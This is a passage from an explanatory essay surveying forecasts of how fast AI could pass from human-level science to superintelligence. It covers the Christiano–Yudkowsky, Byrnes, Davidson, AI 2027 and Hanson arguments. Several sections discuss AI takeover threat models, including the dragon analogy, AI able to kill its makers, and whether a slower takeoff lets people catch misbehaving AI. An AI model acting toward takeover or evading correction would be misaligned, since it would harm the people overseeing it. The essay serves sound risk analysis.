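This made the view hard to test. Christiano argued that if strange prototypes can jump from useless to world-ending, some should also jump from useless to enormously valuable. Yudkowsky answered that regulation would often stop such prototypes from earning money. He also thinks the decisive system may be special, perhaps because it is the first to find "the real core of generality". Christiano called such models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but the two struggled to find anything before the end that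 they would predict differently. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big deal in ten years without anything like AGI. Strong revenue from ordinary AI is therefore much weaker evidence against his view than Christiano would like, but the years before a threshold is crossed also give it little support.

### Returns on cognitive investment

Yudkowsky complained that the whole exchange was shallow compared with his own analysis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. That paper examines how much extra ability each further investment in thinking brings. A designer can use computing power or better algorithms to produce better minds, which can then do more design work. If the returns fall steeply, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process fades out, but if they hold up, the process can keep growing.

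The paper uses historical observations to rule out certain curves of investment against output. One example, which Yudkowsky returned to in 2021, is human evolution. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it did not add very many between chimpanzee-like ancestors and people. A small investment in design therefore produced a large gain in ability, which puts a lower bound on the returns over that period.

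The bound is informative, but it covers only the range from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Returns could be high in that range and much lower beyond it. The bound also concerns changes in design, while an AI developer must pay for computing power and failed experiments as well.

Yudkowsky complains that Christiano offers no curve of his own. Christiano says circumstances were different for evolution, then goes back to expecting smoothness. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano should say which curves produced the human leap and how they would combine differently when people build AI. Yudkowsky wondered whether this demand for rigour was unfair, and it applies to his own side as well, because a lower bound on the returns to better brains does not imply that the passage beyond human level would take one month instead of three years.

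### Chimpanzees and humans

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is the strongest historical example for a sudden passage. Set out in steps, Yudkowsky's argument is:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain design. He puts the overlap at 95% or more.
2. Chimpanzees have less than 10% of the human effect on the world.
3. Evolution selected human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, so the ability to do nuclear physics came as a by-product of something more general.
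4. A small change to the design of a mind can therefore add abilities in many areas at once.
5. AI developers may come across a change like this, and they could then enlarge the system much faster than evolution could enlarge a brain.

The 95% figure is only a manner of speaking, since nobody has defined a unit of brain design. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the genetic change was small. The second step is true today but was once less obvious. People had essentially modern brains for well over 100,000 years before they built a nuclear plant, and they needed writing, mathematics and accumulated knowledge to do it. Yudkowsky accepts that this took additional "cognitive tech" but points out that it came very quickly by evolutionary standards. An AI could also learn from what people have already written, so it need not repeat the delay.

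The third step is hard to dispute, and the fourth follows fairly well from the first three. The fifth is a forecast. Yudkowsky imagines that chimpanzees already have perception, memory, concepts and practical skills, and that adding some reflection gives a human. A developer who made the equivalent discovery could build a brain 100 times larger by buying 100 times as many chips, and could run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast. But even if such a discovery exists, it doesn't follow that developers will make it suddenly, or before less general systems have changed the economy.

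Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Evolution smoothly changes how well animals reproduce, which is what it selects for, but their other traits can change very fast. In technology, features that nobody is trying to improve also often change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise much more steadily.

He adds that the human leap is only limited evidence that intelligence comes in jumps if this story was plausible beforehand. If, before looking at any apes, someone gave the story a one-in-three chance of being true in a world where intelligence develops smoothly, the leap would have at least that chance of appearing in such a world. Seeing it could then at most triple the odds of jumps, so a person who started at 20% could go no higher than 43%. If the story had only a 5% chance, the odds could rise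 twentyfold, and the same person could reach 83%.

Yudkowsky responds that explanations invented to excuse awkward evidence often have low prior probabilities. He agrees that AI's path to generality should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, and that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can reach some abilities by another route, by picking up many shallow patterns from large amounts of data. But he thinks Christiano's view requires a particular coincidence, in which AI would have to become general enough to double the world economy over four years, and during that time nobody could find the deeper kind of generality that humans have.

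A reader of "Takeoff speeds" proposed a harder version of the argument, comparing ordinary people with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the usual size. Christiano thought his reply still worked, but a bit less well because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He tried an analogy with half-marathon runners, among whom someone four standard deviations above average is about 50% faster. Successive 50% gains in the land speed record took about eight years each. If information technology improves ten times as fast, AI would go from ordinary human ability to von Neumann's in less than a year. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and concluded that the analogy wasn't very good.

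The AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture if evolution had been selecting for it. He gave a 30% chance to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement, and so avoid a similar oversight.

Ngo focused on culture because chimpanzees already have good general and social skills but conspicuously lack language and teaching. He considered three explanations:

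| Why chimpanzees lack culture | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until an animal has other human-like skills | 40% |
| Evolution overlooked it, partly because language needs both a speaker and a listener | 45% |
| Cultural skills are complex and build on other skills | 15% |

Only the 45% explanation clearly supports Christiano. Work by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass between individuals gives the 40% explanation some mathematical support. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes along a chain of expected length 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. Small gains in memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture worthwhile, whatever evolution was selecting for. Another participant objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others,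 so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

Ngo also doubted that people would avoid evolution's mistakes. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. If an important idea arrives late, developers may apply it with far more computing power than was available earlier, which makes the jump larger. Developers may also not know how to train for the trait they want, so they may train on measurable tasks and get general ability as a by-product, as evolution did.

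Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had missed the main point. A monkey with slightly better culture may have no more offspring than any other monkey, he argued, so evolution may have had little reason to select for culture. Shah compared this to a physicist who picks up abstract algebra very quickly when she needs it. Her algebra jumps only because she had been studying physics. He argued that humans don't have to be cleverer than evolution for progress to be smooth, as long as they choose AI systems for their usefulness.

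Shah's version is the best form of Christiano's reply. It weakens the chimpanzee argument considerably where developers can test for what they want but, as Ngo suggested, helps less where they can't. Ngo concluded that Christiano's reply was plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. A reader pointed out that Ngo's numbers imply an 85% chance that at least one of Christiano's two claims is false. Ngo answered that each further level of the argument made him less confident that they were still discussing the right thing.

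### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues for a sudden passage beyond human level that needs neither a large company nor recursive self-improvement. Byrnes studies how the brain works to help make future brain-like AI safe. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety reason as if large language models (LLMs) will develop smoothly into superintelligence, but he expects a different kind of AI to reach it.

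Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet that same design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has yet found.

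He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive and like progress toward AGI, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, people and AI systems do millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap. He expects human-level AI to need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training, and a thousandth of the computing power used to train LLMs in 2022. He also expects the new AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run could go from one to the other within a week.

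Byrnes attributes such a short gap to how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It wouldn't impress anyone until it could do something LLMs couldn't, and by then he thinks it would have nearly everything it needed for superintelligence. Its makers could then run it faster, enlarge it and copy it. Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name something that would still hold such a system back after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

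Byrnes uses Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. Many people who expect LLMs to take off quickly think difficulty will rise but effort will rise faster. Byrnes thinks difficulty will be low for the new kind of AI, so effort need not increase. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who emphasised in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that AI would be far better at AI research than inefficient human brains and institutions. Byrnes agrees that it would be, but says an AI that good at research has already passed the important and controversial part.

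Byrnes's two years begin before par-human STEM AI exists, so his second interval would be shorter than two years. His first interval could be long, since in 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which puts the end of that interval between about 2030 and 2050. LLMs would spread in the meantime, but he does not expect a four-year doubling of world output before superintelligence.

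Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered that the new kind of AI would also appear in a weaker version first. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs and run it inefficiently on enormous clusters. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they took many years to develop, so a simple core does not imply quick development.

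Greenblatt also used AlphaZero's history to estimate how wide the human range is. He measures it in standard deviations (SD) of skill among human Go players, and puts a skilled player 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5 SD. He estimates that if ten times the computing power adds 2–4 SD, the program needs roughly 30 to 300 times the computing power to get from the first level to the second. He expects a tenfold increase to add less, about 1.2 SD, when more general AI is matching top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would require nearly 40,000 times the computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as in the illustration at the start, these three increases would take about 1.5, 2.5 and 4.6 years.

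He suggests that inefficiency would hold progress back. Early versions might need 1,000 times the computing power of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take real research. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an outline of how the brain works would resolve the remaining problems. He estimates that takeoff would last about six months to a few years, depending on the starting point, with some chance of a decade.

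Byrnes replied that adding imitation to a brain-like system would hinder it. If Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said, she would understand less than if she asked him what he meant. He compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, by this analogy, LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans, which is very different from an AI built in a basement.

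A third participant argued that evolution could have built the brain only through many small changes that were each useful, so partial copies of it should be useful too. Another replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes shows that a sudden passage without self-improvement is coherent. But in the post he does not defend his two most important premises, that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that brain-like AI will need very little computing power. Someone who doubts either premise has little reason to accept his estimate of 0–30 person-years. Greenblatt's objection is also more general, because it requires only that developers will use an inefficient early version if it is valuable enough.

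### The dispute over "The Problem"

In 2025 MIRI published *The Problem*, a short statement of why it expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. *The Problem* claimed that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. A critic objected that this was false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, code and recognising dogs in photographs.

A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic. By his count, programs took about eight years to go from first playing Go to far surpassing people, and about 40 years in chess. But he thought the claim was closer to the truth for tasks with a fixed standard. If a job requires an error rate below 10%, an image program that misses that standard is useless. Once a later program meets it, that program is immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired. He offered to rewrite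 the passage to say that people usually become unable to compete within "a handful of years".

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thought the rewrite would change the whole argument. If AI roughly matches humans at a wide range of work for several years before superintelligence arrives, people can study it, use it for safety research and see how serious the situation is. He thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A contributor from MIRI replied that the risk looked much the same either way, and that a short introduction for the public could not cover every version of the view. Shlegeris answered that an honest account should still mention the window, because many readers' disagreement with MIRI depends on it.

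Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, drew a related complaint from the reviewer Clara Collier. In a passage quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have explained it. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot" at making AI safe.

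Yudkowsky denies that this follows. He asks people to imagine raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down their city. Whether it grows up in a day or a decade, they can practise only on a young dragon, and what they learn has to work the first time on an adult. Shlegeris agrees that the two situations differ but says this doesn't show that the lessons will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even though the two places differ.

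Yudkowsky responded with an example in which two dozen things change once AI becomes able to kill its makers. Careful developers notice early signs of 12, foresee another six, and miss the other six. He doubts that even two-thirds of their safety measures would still work at that point, and thinks that two-thirds would not be enough. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any record of past failures, but the example shows that he would remain pessimistic even if Christiano were right about speed.

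## The case for a short but continuous passage

Someone can reject both Yudkowsky's threshold and Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence, accept Christiano's smooth curves, and still expect the second interval to last only months or a few years. On this view, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and a company can run a great many AI researchers at high speed.

### Copies and speed

Suppose a company has AI as good as a capable human researcher and can run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. In one calendar year the copies do a million researcher-years of work. But no copy gets more than ten years of serial thought, in which each step builds on the one before.

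The difference matters because only some research can be divided up. The copies could check every line of a huge program in an afternoon. But at ten times human speed, a chain of reasoning that would take one person 20 years still takes two years, however many copies there are. Experiments add delays that faster thinking doesn't shorten. A three-month training run still lasts three months, which is two and a half years of thinking time for each copy.

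Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expect the leading company to have computing power equivalent to ten million Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2027. They estimate that 5% of it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. In a year, each of these agents would do 30 years of serial work, and together they would do 1.5 million researcher-years of work.

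Kokotajlo and Lifland expect progress to increase far less than in proportion to research labour. If a company's researchers worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22%, so research would go about 7 times as fast. Also having 30 times as many researchers would only triple that speed, so 900 times the labour would produce about 21 times the progress.

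Making every worker as good as the best researcher multiplies the total by 2.5, and the blind spots that copies share cut it by about half. The result is 26, rounded to 25. The inputs are weak, since one of the polls behind the 22% had six respondents. Still, multiplying the number of copies by their speed could easily overstate progress by a factor of forty.

### Davidson's model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents the first detailed model of how such feedback would develop before AI could do everything. The model measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it, could do so within a year, and had enough chips to replace everyone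 doing the task.

Davidson's model counts tasks, though summaries such as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* often describe it in terms of jobs. AI can take over half the tasks in a job without eliminating the job. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

He first estimates how much more effective compute training requires for full automation than for 20% automation. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor near 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only 10 to 100. His estimate of 10,000 is a compromise between the two.

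He then estimates the speed from human investment alone. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. Once investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, he expects software quality to double about every 2.2 years, and computing power per dollar and world spending on AI chips each to double about every three years. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run, up to a limit. Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. A more careful simulation, still without automation, gives twelve years.

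The last step adds AI's own contribution. Suppose AI does half the tasks in some line of research. People can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles if AI keeps pace. AI may also do much more of its half than people did, which helps until the human half becomes the bottleneck. With Davidson's guess about how tight that bottleneck is, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³:

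| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest multiplier | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The full model gives smaller gains because it assumes that part of research depends on equipment and computing experiments, which neither people nor AI can replace. Faster research still raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, which speeds up research again. This loop cuts the twelve years to about five without a sudden jump.

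Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs. The median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because some runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He then used his judgement to adjust the results for a possible sudden jump in ability (he gives a substantial one about a 6% chance) and for ordinary delays. His own median is three years, with a range of 0.3 to 20 years.

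He expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation, even though he accepts that harder problems, expensive experiments or long training runs could slow progress. AI would multiply the labour going into AI software by more than ten, and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, so he expects the next doubling to take a month or less. His main model uses a slower doubling time of 2.5 years for past progress. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would give a doubling in three months.

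Davidson thinks Christiano is probably right that takeoff will be continuous, but adds that it may still be very fast. In his median results, five years before full automation, world output doubles every 8.4 years. Two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, and one year before, every 0.7 years. If one interpolates smoothly between these rates, output grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. The calculation is rough, because the medians come from different runs and the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

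Some of Davidson's inputs are out of date. His median date for full automation was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updating his model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. He also assumed that training AI capable of full automation would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He based this on comparisons with the brain, but forecasters now have direct measurements of what AI can do. When he reran the model with a requirement of about 10³¹, the median date became 2034 and the median takeoff 1.7 years. If full automation is easier than he assumed, takeoff is probably shorter as well as sooner. But he has since lowered his estimate of the returns to research effort, which points towards a slower takeoff.

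### The AI 2027 ladder

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows this kind of takeoff month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after breaking with OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his co-author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, as ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative.

The takeoff forecast behind the scenario has four rungs:

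- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of them as it has researchers, on 5% of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
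- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without help from AI or additional chips. They then estimate how much faster research would go with AI at each level, and simulate the calendar time. All the figures assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

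| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5× to 25× | 4 months | 0 to 11 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 4 months | 2 weeks to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 2 months | days to over 100 years |

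A simple formula approximates these medians. If a step would take humans alone T years, and the speed-up rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, the calendar time is T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁). For the middle step this is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.3, or 0.3 years. The early part of each step takes most of the time because the speed-up is still low.

The 19-year estimate depends heavily on one guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of human-paced research to reach an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to reach a superhuman one. Those five years increase total research effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so effort must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to superhuman took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60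 years instead of 19, and the calendar time would be eleven months instead of four.

Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Much of the upper tail comes from runs in which software improvements on a fixed stock of chips nearly stall. A few professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of about seven months and one year.

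### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a model that covers both intervals. It starts with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next stage is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete. The model also adds "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence. TED-AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work.

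TED-AI is the closest milestone to par-human STEM AI. It sets a higher standard, since it has to equal top experts, but it excludes the physical side of experiments. A superhuman AI researcher is a worse match because it might be useless at chemistry. If coding is automated first, as the forecasters expect, and laboratory work causes no great delay, par-human STEM AI arrives between the automated coder and TED-AI.

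| Forecast | From | To | Length | Place in the two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI for 20% of cognitive tasks | AI for 100% | Median 3 years (0.3 to 20) | Mostly the end of the first |
| Davidson | AI for 100% of cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Roughly the second |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | The second, plus a short run-up |
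| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | About 9 months between median dates | Roughly the second |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland's view) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 | The second, plus a run-up |

Lifland's 60% estimate leaves a 40% chance that the transition from automated coder takes three years or more. His model alone gave only a 43% chance of less than three years. He raised it mainly because AI would also help design and make chips, which the model ignores.

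The new model predicts a slower takeoff largely because of how it treats "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the research, better taste speeds up progress, but further improvements also get harder to find. If each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, and the first takes d months, n doublings take d × (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b) months. In the AI 2027 forecast, b was about 0.7, so eight doublings would take only about three times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, b is 1.2 if only taste improves, and eight doublings take more than 16 times as long as the first. In 38% of simulations, b is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which makes takeoff faster than it would be from taste alone.

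Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates twice in the following year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both of their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) attributes the change mostly to the length of coding tasks that AI can complete growing faster than they had expected. He also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder must handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

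The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the method more than the dates. It extrapolates "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the growth would take 44 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from today's uplift, which companies could measure better than they do.

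The authors also found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in their old scenario. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

### From AI research to the rest of science

These models mostly concern AI research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what happens when AI can do research in general. They argue that such AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's potential research effort grows about 25-fold a year.

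Suppose AI's research effort equals 1% of humanity's and keeps growing 25-fold a year. It would match humanity's after about 17 months and be 25 times as large a year later. This doesn't require any AI to be smarter than a good scientist, so scientific progress could start to speed up as soon as AI matches humans at STEM work, while superintelligence is still some way off.

Running more copies of an AI could compress a century of progress more in some fields than in others. Mathematics and software need little except thought and chips, but a trial that follows patients for ten years still takes ten years, unless better theory or simulation makes it unnecessary. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about total progress than as a claim about any particular field.

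Developers and prominent researchers have also begun to suggest dates. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If the trend holds, it said, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper that looks further ahead. According to the magazine *Exame*'s report on the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

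The two claims are consistent, since at one doubling every four months, going from a week's work to three months' work takes about 15 months. They may also share a weakness, because both extrapolate a trend that might not continue. They are more relevant to when the first interval ends than to how long the second lasts, because an AI could finish an assigned months-long project and still be poor at deciding which projects are worth doing.

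### Disputes about the models

A common objection applies Amdahl's law, from computing, to research. Under this law, the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research isn't a fixed list of tasks. An AI that picked experiments five times as informative would bring five times the progress even if nobody ran them any faster.

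The reply is sound, but it makes the forecast depend on how far AI can surpass people at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the room for improvement is at least a thousandfold. Their evidence includes a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers, with about two-thirds of that gap (on a logarithmic scale) due to taste. This suggests that returns are still high near the top of the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate to estimate how far those returns continue beyond it, and they call their reasoning on this highly speculative.

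Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this order of events. They argue that AI may automate much ordinary work before it automates AI research, because research requires such a broad set of abilities. They also expect the need for experiments to keep r, the return to research effort, near or below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research requires broad abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early because companies have strong reasons to do so and the necessary data, and the work requires few physical skills. The early automation of coding supports Kokotajlo and Lifland so far. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the rest of research, the economy would change a great deal before the second interval began, much as Christiano expects.

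The amount of judgement in the forecasts is harder to defend. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Two relied mainly on surveys and gave 26x and 24x. The third broke the speed-up into its causes and gave 417x, which they rejected partly because it felt too high. They may well have been right to reject it, but they kept their figure of 5x for the superhuman coder, which came from a similar breakdown. They acknowledge relying on intuition and say there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

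Some of the errors were in the model's structure. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records that Lifland revised the forecast for superhuman coders in May 2025 in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. Rebuilding the model in December moved its median by three to five years. The AI Futures Project conceded that the old version had not properly accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI, and had left out computing power for experiments. These corrections changed the authors' views more than any new evidence about AI had. Lifland's own median had been 2030, later than the old model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

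The August update addresses another complaint, that nobody knows what length of coding task would correspond to an automated coder. It adds coding uplift and company revenue, giving three ways to estimate a date. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer, but he chose the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. Lifland and Kokotajlo also still disagree about as much as before, despite sharing a model and seeing the same evidence.

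Until August, the model also left out the time needed to retrain the AI on better algorithms. Adding that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third author, suspects that other steps are missing, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a six-month minimum on the time from automated coder to TED-AI. He also shortens many of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in making chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on when an automated coder will arrive. When the model was released, he expected little evidence about takeoff to appear over the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than better measurements of the inputs.

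## The case for decades

In Davidson's model and those of the AI Futures Project, the second interval lasts about a year, with wide uncertainty. Many other researchers expect AI to change the world over decades, but most of them mean the first interval, or the time firms and governments will take to adopt AI. They seldom say how long AI would take to get from human-level science to superintelligence, and some of them expect extremely fast growth once AI can do most human work.

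### Hanson's many tools

Robin Hanson made the best-known case against a sudden takeoff in 2008, in a long series of blog posts debating Yudkowsky. They disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thinks ability consists mostly of many separate tools and a great deal of knowledge about particular things, which he calls "content". He thinks a better overall design helps but can't supply that content.

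Robin Hanson thinks an insect's intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things robustly in a complicated environment, though AI researchers might argue that they can already reproduce its core functions (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). If human intelligence is like that too, developers will have to build it up piece by piece, and an AI that discovers one improvement to itself will get better at a few things, not at everything.

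Language models fit this picture only partly. They get much of their ability from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is consistent with Hanson's emphasis on content. But they acquire it through one general training method, without anyone having to build a separate tool for each skill.

Hanson's test case for self-improvement was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. The laboratory built computer tools and used them to build better ones. Its work was influential, but it never outgrew the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky answered that this feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve the staff's brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop would be for AI.

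Hanson doubts that a single project could outrun the world. He argues that most innovations are small and spread between firms, so rivals improve at nearly the same time. He is responding to a scenario in which a small team finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI and quickly pulls ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage, from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

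*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that a sudden local takeover would require an advance that comes as a large jump, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret within one project for a long time. It considers each of these rare and the combination rarer still. If one advance in ten had each property, and the properties were independent, one in a thousand would have all three. But AI already improves abilities broadly, which leaves only two rare properties. Those two may not be independent, since a company that makes a large jump has more reason to hide it.

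His remaining argument comes from economic history. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Large parts of the world sped up together each time. The first transition made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second about 67 times. If AI brought a third transition of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

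Hanson's view doesn't fit the label "decades" well. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him in 2023 as predicting that the next transition, probably to an economy dominated by AI, would last roughly a decade, and that another might plausibly follow within a year or two. He thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal whether AI is misbehaving. But he extrapolates from only two past transitions, neither of which involved machines that could do research. His case is stronger against one project leaving the world behind than against a short second interval, because the whole economy could pass through that interval quickly.

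### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to expect slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products. Adoption begins with individual users and ends with whole organisations changing how they work. Narayanan gives examples in a set of slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually lead to software tailored to each person.

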